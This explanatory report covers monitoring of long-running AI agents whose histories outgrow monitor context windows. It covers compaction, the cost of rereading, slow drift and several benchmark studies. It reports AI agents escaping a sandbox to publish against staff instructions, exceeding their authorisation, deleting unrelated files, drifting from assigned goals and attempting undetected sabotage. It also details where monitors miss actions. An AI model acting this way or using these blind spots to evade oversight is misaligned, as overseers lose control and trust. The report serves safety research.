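# Monitoring AI agents whose histories are too long for the monitor to read

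## How agent histories outgrow their monitors

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions and whatever has happened so far, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses again. Each action and its result make up a step, and the ordered record of a run's steps is the agent's history, or trajectory. A monitor is a separate model, classifier or statistical test that examines this record, or the agent's internal state, and flags problems such as broken rules, stolen data or gradual drift from the assigned goal. Many monitors are language models too, so they have the same limits on how much they can read as the agents they watch, and long runs now exceed those limits.

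Language models read and write text as tokens, which are word fragments; a hundred tokens make about 75 English words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, about a million for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leading models of early 2026. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, and some are far longer. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gathered 57 real sessions from volunteers for *CONTEXTECHO*, a benchmark for changes in an agent's persona. Most of the sessions were software work, and each had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. The session they used to compare models had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. A record of that length overflows a million-token window if its steps average more than 104 tokens, and opening one ordinary source file takes more than that.

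### How an agent's outputs become its inputs

A language model keeps no working memory between calls. At step 300, the software around the model sends it the task description and the actions and observations from the first 299 steps, or as much of them as the software has kept. What the agent wrote at step 12, if kept, is therefore part of the evidence it uses to choose its action at step 300.

Suppose the agent misreads an error message at step 12 and notes that a set of tests is obsolete. Nothing later in the context marks the note as a guess. At step 40 the agent skips the tests because of the note, and at step 90 it deletes them because nothing has used them since. Each choice is reasonable given the text before it. Errors can also persist outside the context, in files that the agent writes early and reads hours later. Many mistakes get corrected because a failed build or an annoyed user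 reveals them, but the others last. Failures to follow a rule often go unnoticed in this way, since the code runs just as well when the agent ignores the rule.

As an agent's history grows, the original instructions become a smaller part of what it reads. A 1,000-token task description makes up 10% of a 10,000-token context but only 0.2% of a 500,000-token one. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training specifically for retention produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

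### Kinds of monitor

A step-level monitor judges each action separately, while a history-level monitor judges where a sequence of actions is heading. OpenAI moved towards history-level monitoring after trouble with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on asked for a submission on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published on GitHub. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it grows and can halt the session until the user has looked at it. In replays of a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI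 judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

Monitors also differ in when they act. A live monitor reaches its verdict while there is still time to intervene. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built in August 2026 to look for attempts to escape a test environment and block them before they run. An offline monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted, and people then examine what it flags. Offline review can be slower and more thorough, but the damage may already be done. A live monitor has to answer between one step and the next, so the time needed to read a long history is a bigger problem for it than for an offline monitor.

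Third, monitors differ in what they read. Most read the text of the agent's actions, their results and any written reasoning. Others read activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that developers train to detect some property from those numbers. A probe reuses values the agent has already computed, so it takes little extra compute per token and needs no context window of its own. It does need access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own models but an outside customer generally lacks.

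### Three limits on reading

A history can defeat a monitor in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

An agent's history may not fit in the monitor's context window. A larger window only postpones this problem, because a run can always continue until it outgrows the window. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, kept a single agent session going through 89 tasks and 80 million tokens, a total that may count some text more than once, by continually deleting old material from the agent's context. In their benchmarks, they held the context to 80,000 tokens, about 30% of the models' windows. The agent could work without most of its history, but a monitor looking for a gradual change over those 89 tasks would find it harder to do so.

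A monitor may read a history unreliably even when the history fits in its context window. A model's effective context is the length up to which it does a given task reliably, and this is often shorter than the window. Frontier models miss dangerous actions more often in long transcripts than in short ones. Because effective context depends on the task, a model that can find a quoted sentence in a million tokens may still fail to notice a pattern spread across them.

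Or it may fit, and the monitor may read it well, at a cost that nobody will pay at every step. Suppose that each step adds *k* tokens and that the monitor rereads the whole record after every step. It reads *k* tokens after the first step, 2*k* after the second and *nk* after the *n*th. The total is

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 ≈ *k*·*n*²/2.

An agent that takes 1,000 steps at 500 tokens each produces a history of 500,000 tokens. A monitor that reads the history once, at the end, processes that many tokens, but one that rereads it after every step processes about 250 million. Doubling the number of steps doubles the length of the history and roughly quadruples the number of tokens a rereading monitor processes. At the same assumed 500 tokens per step, a run of 9,643 steps produces a history of 4.8 million tokens, and a monitor that rereads it after every step processes about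 23 billion.

Checking less often reduces the number of tokens the monitor has to read. With a check every 100 steps, the 1,000-step run needs ten readings totaling 2.75 million tokens. But a harmful action can then go unread for up to 99 more steps, and at any fixed interval the total number of tokens read still grows with the square of the run's length.

Prefix caching also helps. When a request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server can reuse the internal values it already computed. Semenov and Dorofeev note that this substantially reduces computation. Caching works well when the monitor reads the complete history, because new steps are added only at the end. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones, the 250 million tokens in the example would cost about as much as 25 million. But the total cost still grows quadratically, and caching does not help if the history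 exceeds the monitor's context window or the monitor reads it badly. A monitor that drops the oldest steps to stay within its window also loses much of the benefit, because the beginning of its input changes each time.

A monitor could instead read each step once and carry a short state forward. With a state of 1,000 tokens, it would process 1.5 million tokens over the 1,000-step run, and this total would grow in proportion to the run's length. The monitor's effectiveness would then depend on how much of the relevant history such a small state can hold.

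### Compaction and the monitor's own shortening

Agents also run into the first limit, and the common solution is compaction. When the context approaches the limit, often at 70% to 90% of the window, the software pauses the agent and has a language model summarise the history. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there. Compaction is routine in long coding sessions. Ding and colleagues found 169 compactions in 42 of their 57 sessions, an average of about four in each of the 42.

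Semenov and Dorofeev object that nobody can predict what a summary will leave out, and that the agent cannot detect the omission from the summary alone. A prose summary also tends to lose the links between an observation, the resulting decision and the action that followed, and the summarising model may add errors. Semenov and Dorofeev are promoting an alternative, so they have reason to emphasise these faults, but the faults follow fairly directly from how compaction works. A simpler method is truncation, which drops the oldest turns until the rest fits. Truncation takes little compute and adds no false information, but it selects only by age, so it can discard a standing instruction from the first hour along with an old directory listing.

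All of this changes what is in the agent's context. A monitor that shortens the record for its own use does so separately. The software that runs an agent can keep a full log after the agent's context has shrunk, and Ding and colleagues reconstructed the model's context from both before and after a compaction. So either loss can occur without the other. If compaction drops a rule from the agent's context, the agent may start to break it, but a monitor with the full log still has both the rule and the breach. If the monitor's summary drops the rule, the agent may still have it in context and break it anyway, and the monitor will have no rule to check the behaviour against.

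A monitor that reads only the agent's current context misses everything omitted in all the compactions so far. It also has to rely on a summary written by a model, which in many systems is the same model it is monitoring. If the agent had already begun to drift, its summary of the earlier work may reflect that.

### What companies have disclosed

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, found only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about offline monitoring of their own internal agents by June 2026. Both companies tested their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions. GovAI judged that outsiders could not assess the systems from what the companies had released. Anthropic gave the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flagged, but not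 the share that passed later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had caught everything its employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asked companies to publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of use, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate describes the monitoring system as of July 21, 2026, and OpenAI was already expanding the system, according to The Straits Times's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By the end of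 October, OpenAI was claiming that its monitoring covered all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 conceded that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, without giving a percentage. It also acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

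OpenAI has published more about how its monitors read. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. The probes pass on activity that looks suspicious and a random 5% of the rest, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Internal Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and at every compaction. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for this traffic. The layers save computing by reserving the most intensive reading for a few cases. In August, OpenAI had estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

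With long histories, it matters how much each layer can see. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI reports in *OpenAI* (2026) that the reviewer works from the same context the agent had when it acted, while the investigative agent can read the agent's entire history. But the investigator starts work only when the reviewer flags something. If this description is right, a change that spreads over several context windows and looks harmless within each could pass the reviewer every time, so the investigator would never read the full history. The coverage figures would still count all of that traffic as monitored.

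## Slow drift as a signal that no single step carries

A monitor can read every step of a run and still miss a change in the agent's behaviour, because no single step holds enough evidence to justify an alarm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly in any of them. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to catch as it happens because each action that contributes to it looks plausible on its own. The Role–Goal–Evidence monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) works on whole trajectories because scores for single steps are weak evidence of drift.

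### Slow signals, bursts and split evidence

A slow signal is evidence that is too weak to see in any one step but becomes clear when a monitor combines many steps. Suppose a coding agent that used to run the tests after 90% of its edits now runs them after 85%. One skipped test run is little evidence of a change, since the agent has always skipped some. But over 2,000 edits, it skips about 300 runs instead of 200, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

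A burst signal appears in one step or a short run of steps. If the agent uploads a customer database to a public server, the monitor can reach a verdict from that step alone.

Evidence can also be scattered across a history without any slow drift. Say a company forbids paying any supplier more than $10,000 without approval, and the agent settles a $12,000 invoice in three payments of $4,000, hundreds of steps apart. The payments break the rule only when added together. An average over the whole run would not reveal the breach, because three ordinary-looking payments among thousands of steps barely change the average. The monitor has to track how much each supplier has received.

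The three cases differ in how much evidence survives when steps are deleted from the record. If the upload is deleted, no burst remains. If any one of the payments is deleted, the remaining $8,000 breaks no rule. But the evidence of skipped tests is just as strong with any one edit missing. A monitor that reads a random tenth of the steps therefore has a 10% chance of seeing the upload and a 0.1% chance of seeing all three payments. It can still expect to find about 30 skipped test runs in 200 edits where it should find 20, which is weaker evidence than the full record provides but still suggestive.

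A sudden, lasting change in behaviour can produce a slow signal, meaning that each step holds little evidence of the change. If the agent's testing rate drops from 90% to 85% at step 2,000, a monitor needs hundreds of edits to be confident of the drop. If the agent stops testing altogether at that step, the monitor needs only a few steps to notice. A gradual change can eventually lead to individual steps that anyone would flag.

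Drift can also be intermittent. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) places the start of drift at the step where the agent's actions stop following any acceptable route through the task. After that, the agent may return to useful work for several steps before it strays again. A monitor that resets its estimate of drift after a few good steps would repeatedly discard the evidence from earlier steps.

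### An agent that widens its task

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a login bug. The agent fixes it, updates the security library that the login code depends on, tidies the other modules that use the library, and then starts speeding up database queries in those modules. Each step follows naturally from the last, but the database queries have nothing to do with the login bug.

The kind of signal this is depends on what the monitor compares each step with. A monitor that compares each step with the previous one finds only small changes, as in any normal session. If the monitor has kept the user's request and compares each step with that, the work on database queries stands out immediately and can be treated as a burst. The tidying in the middle is harder to judge. One arguable extension of the task means little, but 40 of them, all toward more work and more access, amount to a slow signal.

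*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses a similar example and defines drift by whether the agent is still pursuing its governing objective. An agent that updates a related library is still debugging the login problem, while one that moves on to unrelated queries has drifted. The example does not settle the cases in between. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no standard criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from goal drift.

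A monitor that holds an agent to its first plan will raise false alarms. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch. They checked samples of the work against the assigned goal and the plan each agent had made before coding. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% in the first half of the run to 91.4% in the last quarter, but all of its sampled work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote the plan. A monitor needs a record of those approvals to judge such a run fairly.

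Written limits also affect the agent's behavior. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks and counted how often it did something outside them, such as deleting unrelated files. The rate was 0.0% when the prompt included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, and 17.1% when they removed that statement from the same scenarios. If nobody has written the limits down, a monitor has to guess them too.

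In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered both a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen models, which completed the most tasks, exceeded their authorisation in 43% to 61% of runs. Most violations came early, when agents collected more data than they needed, but a separate group came later, when agents widened the task or carried on past its intended end. The tasks were a stress test, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Although the researchers called the behaviour "authorization drift", they counted a run as drifting if a single tool call matched a list of forbidden ones, so a monitor using that list would be looking for isolated events rather than gradual change.

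### Drift that settles and drift that grows

A simple recurrence describes how drift can develop from step to step. Let *d*(*t*) be the agent's distance from its normal behaviour at step *t*. Then

*d*(*t*+1) = *ρ*·*d*(*t*) + *b* + noise.

Here *ρ* is the share of the current departure that carries over to the next step, for instance because the agent reads its own earlier output. The constant *b* is a steady push in one direction, such as pressure from the agent's surroundings, and the noise averages to zero.

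If *ρ* is between 0 and 1, the agent loses part of its accumulated drift at every step. Drift stops growing, on average, when this loss equals the push *b*. Setting *d*(*t*+1) and *d*(*t*) to the same value *d*\* and leaving out the noise gives *d*\* = *ρ*·*d*\* + *b*, so *d*\* = *b*/(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.005, drift settles at 0.05, coming within 1% of that level in 44 steps. The level is very sensitive to *ρ*, and with the same push it is 0.5 at *ρ* = 0.99 and 5 at *ρ* = 0.999.

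At *ρ* = 1 the agent keeps all its earlier drift, so drift grows by 0.005 per step and averages 50 after 10,000 steps. Above 1, each step amplifies the existing drift, and at *ρ* = 1.01 it passes 70 within 500 steps.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that real drift usually stabilizes. They measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In one task, Llama and Qwen models had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, the models played customers in simulated retail and airline conversations. In both tasks, divergence fluctuated within a band and did not climb steadily.

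Dongre and colleagues estimated where the divergence settled by fitting a line to its change at each turn against its current level. The slope corresponds to *ρ* − 1. For GPT-4.1 and two Llama models in the rewriting task, without any reminders of the rules, the slopes ran from −0.96 to −1.43, which puts *ρ* between 0.04 and −0.43. They read the negative slopes as a force that pulls the model back. But a slope near −1 means that the next turn's divergence hardly depends on the current one, and pure noise around a fixed level would give the same result. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, which leaves seven changes to fit. The results are good evidence against rapid runaway drift in short conversations but weak evidence about runs of thousands of steps. The *ρ* of 0.9 above is an illustration and does not come from their data.

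They also tested whether reminders reduce divergence. Restating the goal twice reduced average divergence in the customer conversations by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. In the rewriting task, the estimated resting level fell for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Drift also seems to settle in conversations between models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes debates between pairs of models on 20 topics, each lasting 20 turns, with every response represented as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses started near those of other models and then moved to a region of their own. Repeated runs of selected models ended in comparable regions. If agents behave similarly, the level at which drift settles will depend on the model. However,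 20 turns are too few to show that a conversation would stay where it ended up.

There is less evidence that drift grows without limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites simulations in which behaviour kept moving away from its starting point unless corrected, and diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey gives that number as an order-of-magnitude estimate because it depends on how varied the agent's real inputs are.

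### A 10,000-step example

Drift that settles at a low level may be harder to detect than drift that grows, because it never becomes obvious. Suppose a monitor scores each step of a 10,000-step run, for example by how far the action departs from the assigned task. Under normal behaviour the scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After step 2,000 their mean rises to 0.05 and stays there. The recurrence with *ρ* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.005 would give almost the same pattern if the push began at step 2,000, since its drift settles within a few dozen steps.

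A single step gives almost no evidence of drift. A score above 2 occurs in 2.3% of normal steps and 2.6% of drifted ones. Even if a monitor were given the exact shift to look for, a typical drifted step would multiply its odds that the agent had drifted by only about 1.00125. Over 8,000 such steps, however, these factors multiply to about 22,000.

Even the plain average of all the scores is enough to reveal the change. Its expected value is

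(2,000 × 0 + 8,000 × 0.05) / 10,000 = 0.04.

The standard error of the whole-run average, its typical random error, is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the average in a drifting run is typically 4 standard errors above normal. If the monitor raises an alarm at 2 standard errors above normal, it raises a false alarm in 2.3% of normal runs. It catches 98% of drifting runs, because their averages scatter around 4 standard errors.

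A monitor that judged each step separately would do far worse. If it raised an alarm whenever a single score passed a threshold, set to give the same 2.3% false alarm rate per run, it would catch about 3% of drifting runs. If it counted the steps with scores above 2 and compared the total with the normal number, it would catch about a third. Most of the evidence is in small differences among unremarkable scores, which are lost when a monitor reduces each step to "flagged" or "not flagged".

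Averaging works because total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. If a shift of 0.05 is present from the first step, the signal reaches 2 standard errors after 1,600 steps and 4 after 6,400. This delay matters to anyone hoping to intervene. In the example, the agent has been drifting for 2,000 steps by step 4,000, but the average is only 1.6 standard errors above normal.

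The example also assumes that the monitor knows the normal mean exactly and that the scores are independent. Both assumptions favour the monitor. A real agent's scores may shift by more than 0.05 when it moves from writing code to debugging, and its earlier outputs influence its later ones. Suppose that neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step between them. The standard error then grows by a factor of √3, and the signal drops from 4 standard errors to 2.3. If the monitor raises its threshold to keep false alarms at 2.3%, it catches 62% of drifting runs. If it ignores the correlation and keeps its old threshold, false alarms rise to about 12%.

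### Studies that found gradual drift

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the agent then received emails and news articles that favored a competing goal, such as profit. Each step was one trading quarter. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They measured the share of its budget that each agent put into stocks that suited its goal, and scored drift from 0 to 1 by how far that share fell below the same agent's share without pressure.

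After 30 quarters of pressure, agents with a simply worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every case. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to the emissions goal without being prompted. Drift rose with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of 16 quarters, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

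In that version, agents drifted more by inaction than by action. They often bought the right stocks with new money but kept old ones they should have sold. A monitor that looks for bad actions can miss this drift, because a quarter in which the agent only fails to sell contains no bad action.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with noise, drift increased with the number of noisy replies. They concluded that agents copy the patterns in their context, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

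*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest rise. Agents worked through 12 coding requests under a fixed rule, while comments in the code gave reasons to break it. When the rule put speed above security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the first request to violations in all ten runs by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule, except for one Grok run with violations at every step.

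Neither study shows that any single run changed gradually. Arike and colleagues' score for actions is cumulative, so it would rise little by little even after a sudden switch. Saebo and colleagues' curve is an average over ten runs, so it would have risen smoothly even if each run had switched abruptly at a different request. The probability of a violation rose gradually in their study, but each violation was easy to detect on its own, since a simple text search for a line of code found it.

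*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compares rules about what an agent must do with rules about what it must not do. In 4,416 trials with 12 models, an agent investigated a software fault under eight formatting rules, and Gamage checked its compliance when it wrote a report after 5 to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for required elements would have missed the decline.

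The general claim that prohibitions fade while positive instructions last rests heavily on the ban on bullet points. Gamage has rule-by-rule records for only four models. At turn 25, Mistral Large 3 still obeyed three of the other four prohibitions in at least 87% of trials, though its compliance with the fourth, a ban on code blocks, had fallen to 53%. Qwen 3.5 also stopped following the bullet-point rule, but it failed to follow a positive instruction, to add a closing tag, in more than half of trials at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. Whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would fade like a formatting rule remains untested.

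### Studies that found early or abrupt change

Some agents fail all at once instead of declining smoothly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports this pattern in *Vending-Bench*, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context window was.

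An agent can also inherit drift from its context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A monitor that used the first steps after such a handover as its baseline would miss the drift, because the agent's behavior would be consistent with that baseline.

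Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run. Models almost always pursued either the new goal or the old one in full. The score measured the portfolio at each step, so it could show an abrupt change that the earlier, cumulative score would have blurred. Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini struggled to return to the goal until the researchers specified in the prompt that the available budget included stocks it already held.

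Other long runs show little drift, or drift that begins early. The game-building runs that Bai and colleagues studied averaged about 1,000 model calls and went through several compactions, yet between 96% and 100% of the sampled operations served the goal. On the largest games, Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5%, and scored 96.2% in the last quarter. This is good evidence that current agents do not simply forget a clear goal, but it does not rule out slow drift, because a language model gave only a yes-or-no verdict on each sampled operation.

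Ding and colleagues found that agents' personas changed early in the coding sessions they collected. To measure persona, they copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. A model judge rated from 0 to 3 how closely the answer matched the reserved manner of a default assistant. They defined drift as the difference between the rating after a real session and the rating after filler text of the same length. Other researchers track persona through activations instead of written answers.

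In the session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Across all 57 sessions, drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 events. Text from unrelated coding sessions shifted the answers about as much as the agent's own history did, so the cause seems to be coding context in general rather than errors that build up over a particular session. The size of the effect is uncertain. Drift averaged 0.165 points across the sessions on the main judge's scores, but scores from judges in five model families differed even on its direction. Drift also varies widely among newer models, from 1.20 points for Opus 5 to almost none for GPT-6. An agent's manner can change without its goals changing, so one that admits to liking Python may still follow every instruction.

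A monitor that learns what is normal from the start of a run can miss early drift. If the change is complete within the first tenth of the session, the baseline will include it, and later steps will look normal. To detect this drift, the monitor needs a baseline from outside the run, such as fresh sessions or the same questions asked after neutral text.

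## Reading the whole history, a window of it, or one piece at a time

A monitor with the full log can read the whole history at once, read only a window such as the latest 100 steps, or divide the history into pieces, judge each piece separately and combine the results. Any of these methods can detect a burst, provided the monitor reads the step that contains it. Slow drift is harder to detect because the evidence is spread over thousands of steps. If the monitor never reads those steps together, it has to combine the evidence afterwards from whatever scores it kept.

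### Reading everything at once

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors that read a coding agent's complete transcript. Each model answered yes or no to whether the agent had done anything harmful, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

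They built two test sets. For the first, they took a harmless Claude Code session and added a plainly malicious command at a single step, such as one that sent the user's data to an outside server. For the second, they took transcripts from MonitorBench, in which a coding agent does something dangerous but less obvious, and lengthened them by joining harmless sessions to them.

The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were added before a MonitorBench transcript. For example, a monitor that missed 1% of dangerous actions in short transcripts would miss 2% to 30% in long ones. The plainly malicious commands also became much harder to detect in long transcripts, and none of the three models caught them all.

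The models did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. Performance dropped steeply for a model that answered without reasoning first, but much less for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Earlier research found a similar pattern. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on managing the context of coding agents, cites findings that language models underuse information in the middle of long prompts.

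Martin and Roger tried several remedies. More reasoning usually helped, but it did not help GPT-5.4 on the lengthened MonitorBench transcripts. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for malicious actions improved detection of the obvious commands, but not of the subtler actions when harmless text came both before and after them.

Checking repeatedly during a run also helped. At each check, the monitor reads the whole transcript up to that point. More frequent checks gave the monitor more chances to read a harmful action while it was still near the end of the text. But the cost of this rereading grows with the square of the run's length, so it would be most expensive on the longest runs.

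Fine-tuning helped the least. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on contexts of 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks greatly improved its performance on a test nearly identical to the training data, but produced no statistically significant gain on MonitorBench. Training on artificial business records, such as a log of spending approvals with a policy to check it against, helped slightly with the obvious commands and made the model worse on MonitorBench. They considered neither dataset good enough to train a monitor for real use, though they think better training could still help.

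Every harmful action in these tests took up a short stretch of the transcript, so the results concern bursts. Martin and Roger suspect that evidence spread over the full context would be even harder to detect, and how their remedies worked gives some reason to agree. Repeating the check helps because the harmful action is recent, and a reminder helps by directing the monitor's attention to individual actions. Neither remedy has an obvious equivalent for the coding agent that gradually skips more of its test runs. The monitor would have to count skipped tests over thousands of edits, and it has no instruction to count if it is asked only about harmful actions.

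### When more text makes a monitor worse

Some of the loss in performance seems to come from length itself. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models performed worse as inputs grew, even on tasks as simple as copying a series of repeated words. The researchers' employer, Chroma, sells retrieval software and so has an interest in that conclusion, but *CORVUS* cites a separate finding that longer inputs can reduce performance even with perfect retrieval.

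Longer histories don't make every monitor worse, though. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether an assistant had leaked one customer's data to another. Each model saw two runs of the same request, which differed only in the other customer's data, and was told to block the response if the assistant's answer changed. Xu varied the length of the sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Five models did about as well on the longest sessions as on the shortest, or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance.

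The average across all seven models declined smoothly with length, but no individual model did. The short-session results didn't predict which two would fail. The sessions were synthetic, and 64 turns is far shorter than a run of thousands of steps, so the stable models may not have reached their limits. A company would still have to test its own monitor at the lengths it expects.

Xu also found that monitors overlook evidence in very short texts if nobody tells them what to look for. In one test, the leaked value was the wrong kind of answer, such as a blood type when the question asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program could identify every such case. Seven language models averaged 58.9%, where guessing scores 50%. Adding one instruction to check that the value suited the field raised the average to 83.8%. A monitor looking for drift might likewise do better with a specific question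 about testing rates than with a general request to find misbehaviour, but these experiments did not cover drift.

A monitor that reads more can also appear to improve when it has only become more likely to reject plans, whether or not they are flawed. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studied monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. It varied the number of actions in each review from one to eight. The study paired each flawed plan with a clean one that differed only in its final action, to measure how often the monitor rejected each kind. Six models judged plans for retail customer service and for tasks that involved several apps.

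On the retail tasks, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 76.5% of flawed plans when it reviewed one action at a time and 97% when it reviewed eight, but its rejection rate for clean plans also rose, from 41.9% to 93.5%. The gap between the two rates measures how well the monitor tells flawed plans from clean ones. It was 60 percentage points, its widest, when the model reviewed two actions at a time, and 3.5 points when it reviewed eight. Measuring only rejections of flawed plans would therefore make the longer reviews look better than they are. All six models did best on both kinds of task when they reviewed one or two actions at a time.

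The main cause was probably missing results rather than length. The agent had not yet carried out the planned actions, so a longer plan contained more steps whose results the monitor could not see. When Han and colleagues supplied the results from a correct run, Llama's rejection rate for clean eight-action plans fell from 93.5% to 29%, and the gap recovered to 49 points. Meaningless padding had no such effect. On the tasks with several apps, supplying the available results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, and the rest is unexplained.

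So the study is weak evidence about monitors that read long, completed histories, where the log already contains all the results. It is better evidence that a catch rate at one length means little without the false alarm rate at the same length. Martin and Roger kept false alarms under 2% on clean transcripts but did not measure the rate precisely, so they trust comparisons of one model at two lengths more than comparisons between models.

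Other monitors often did better when they saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports this result from three environments where agents tried to sabotage their work without being caught. The study also tested a method called extract-and-evaluate, in which one model picks relevant excerpts from the history and another scores them. With GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor on a set of coding tasks, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. In the other settings tested, it matched or beat the alternatives.

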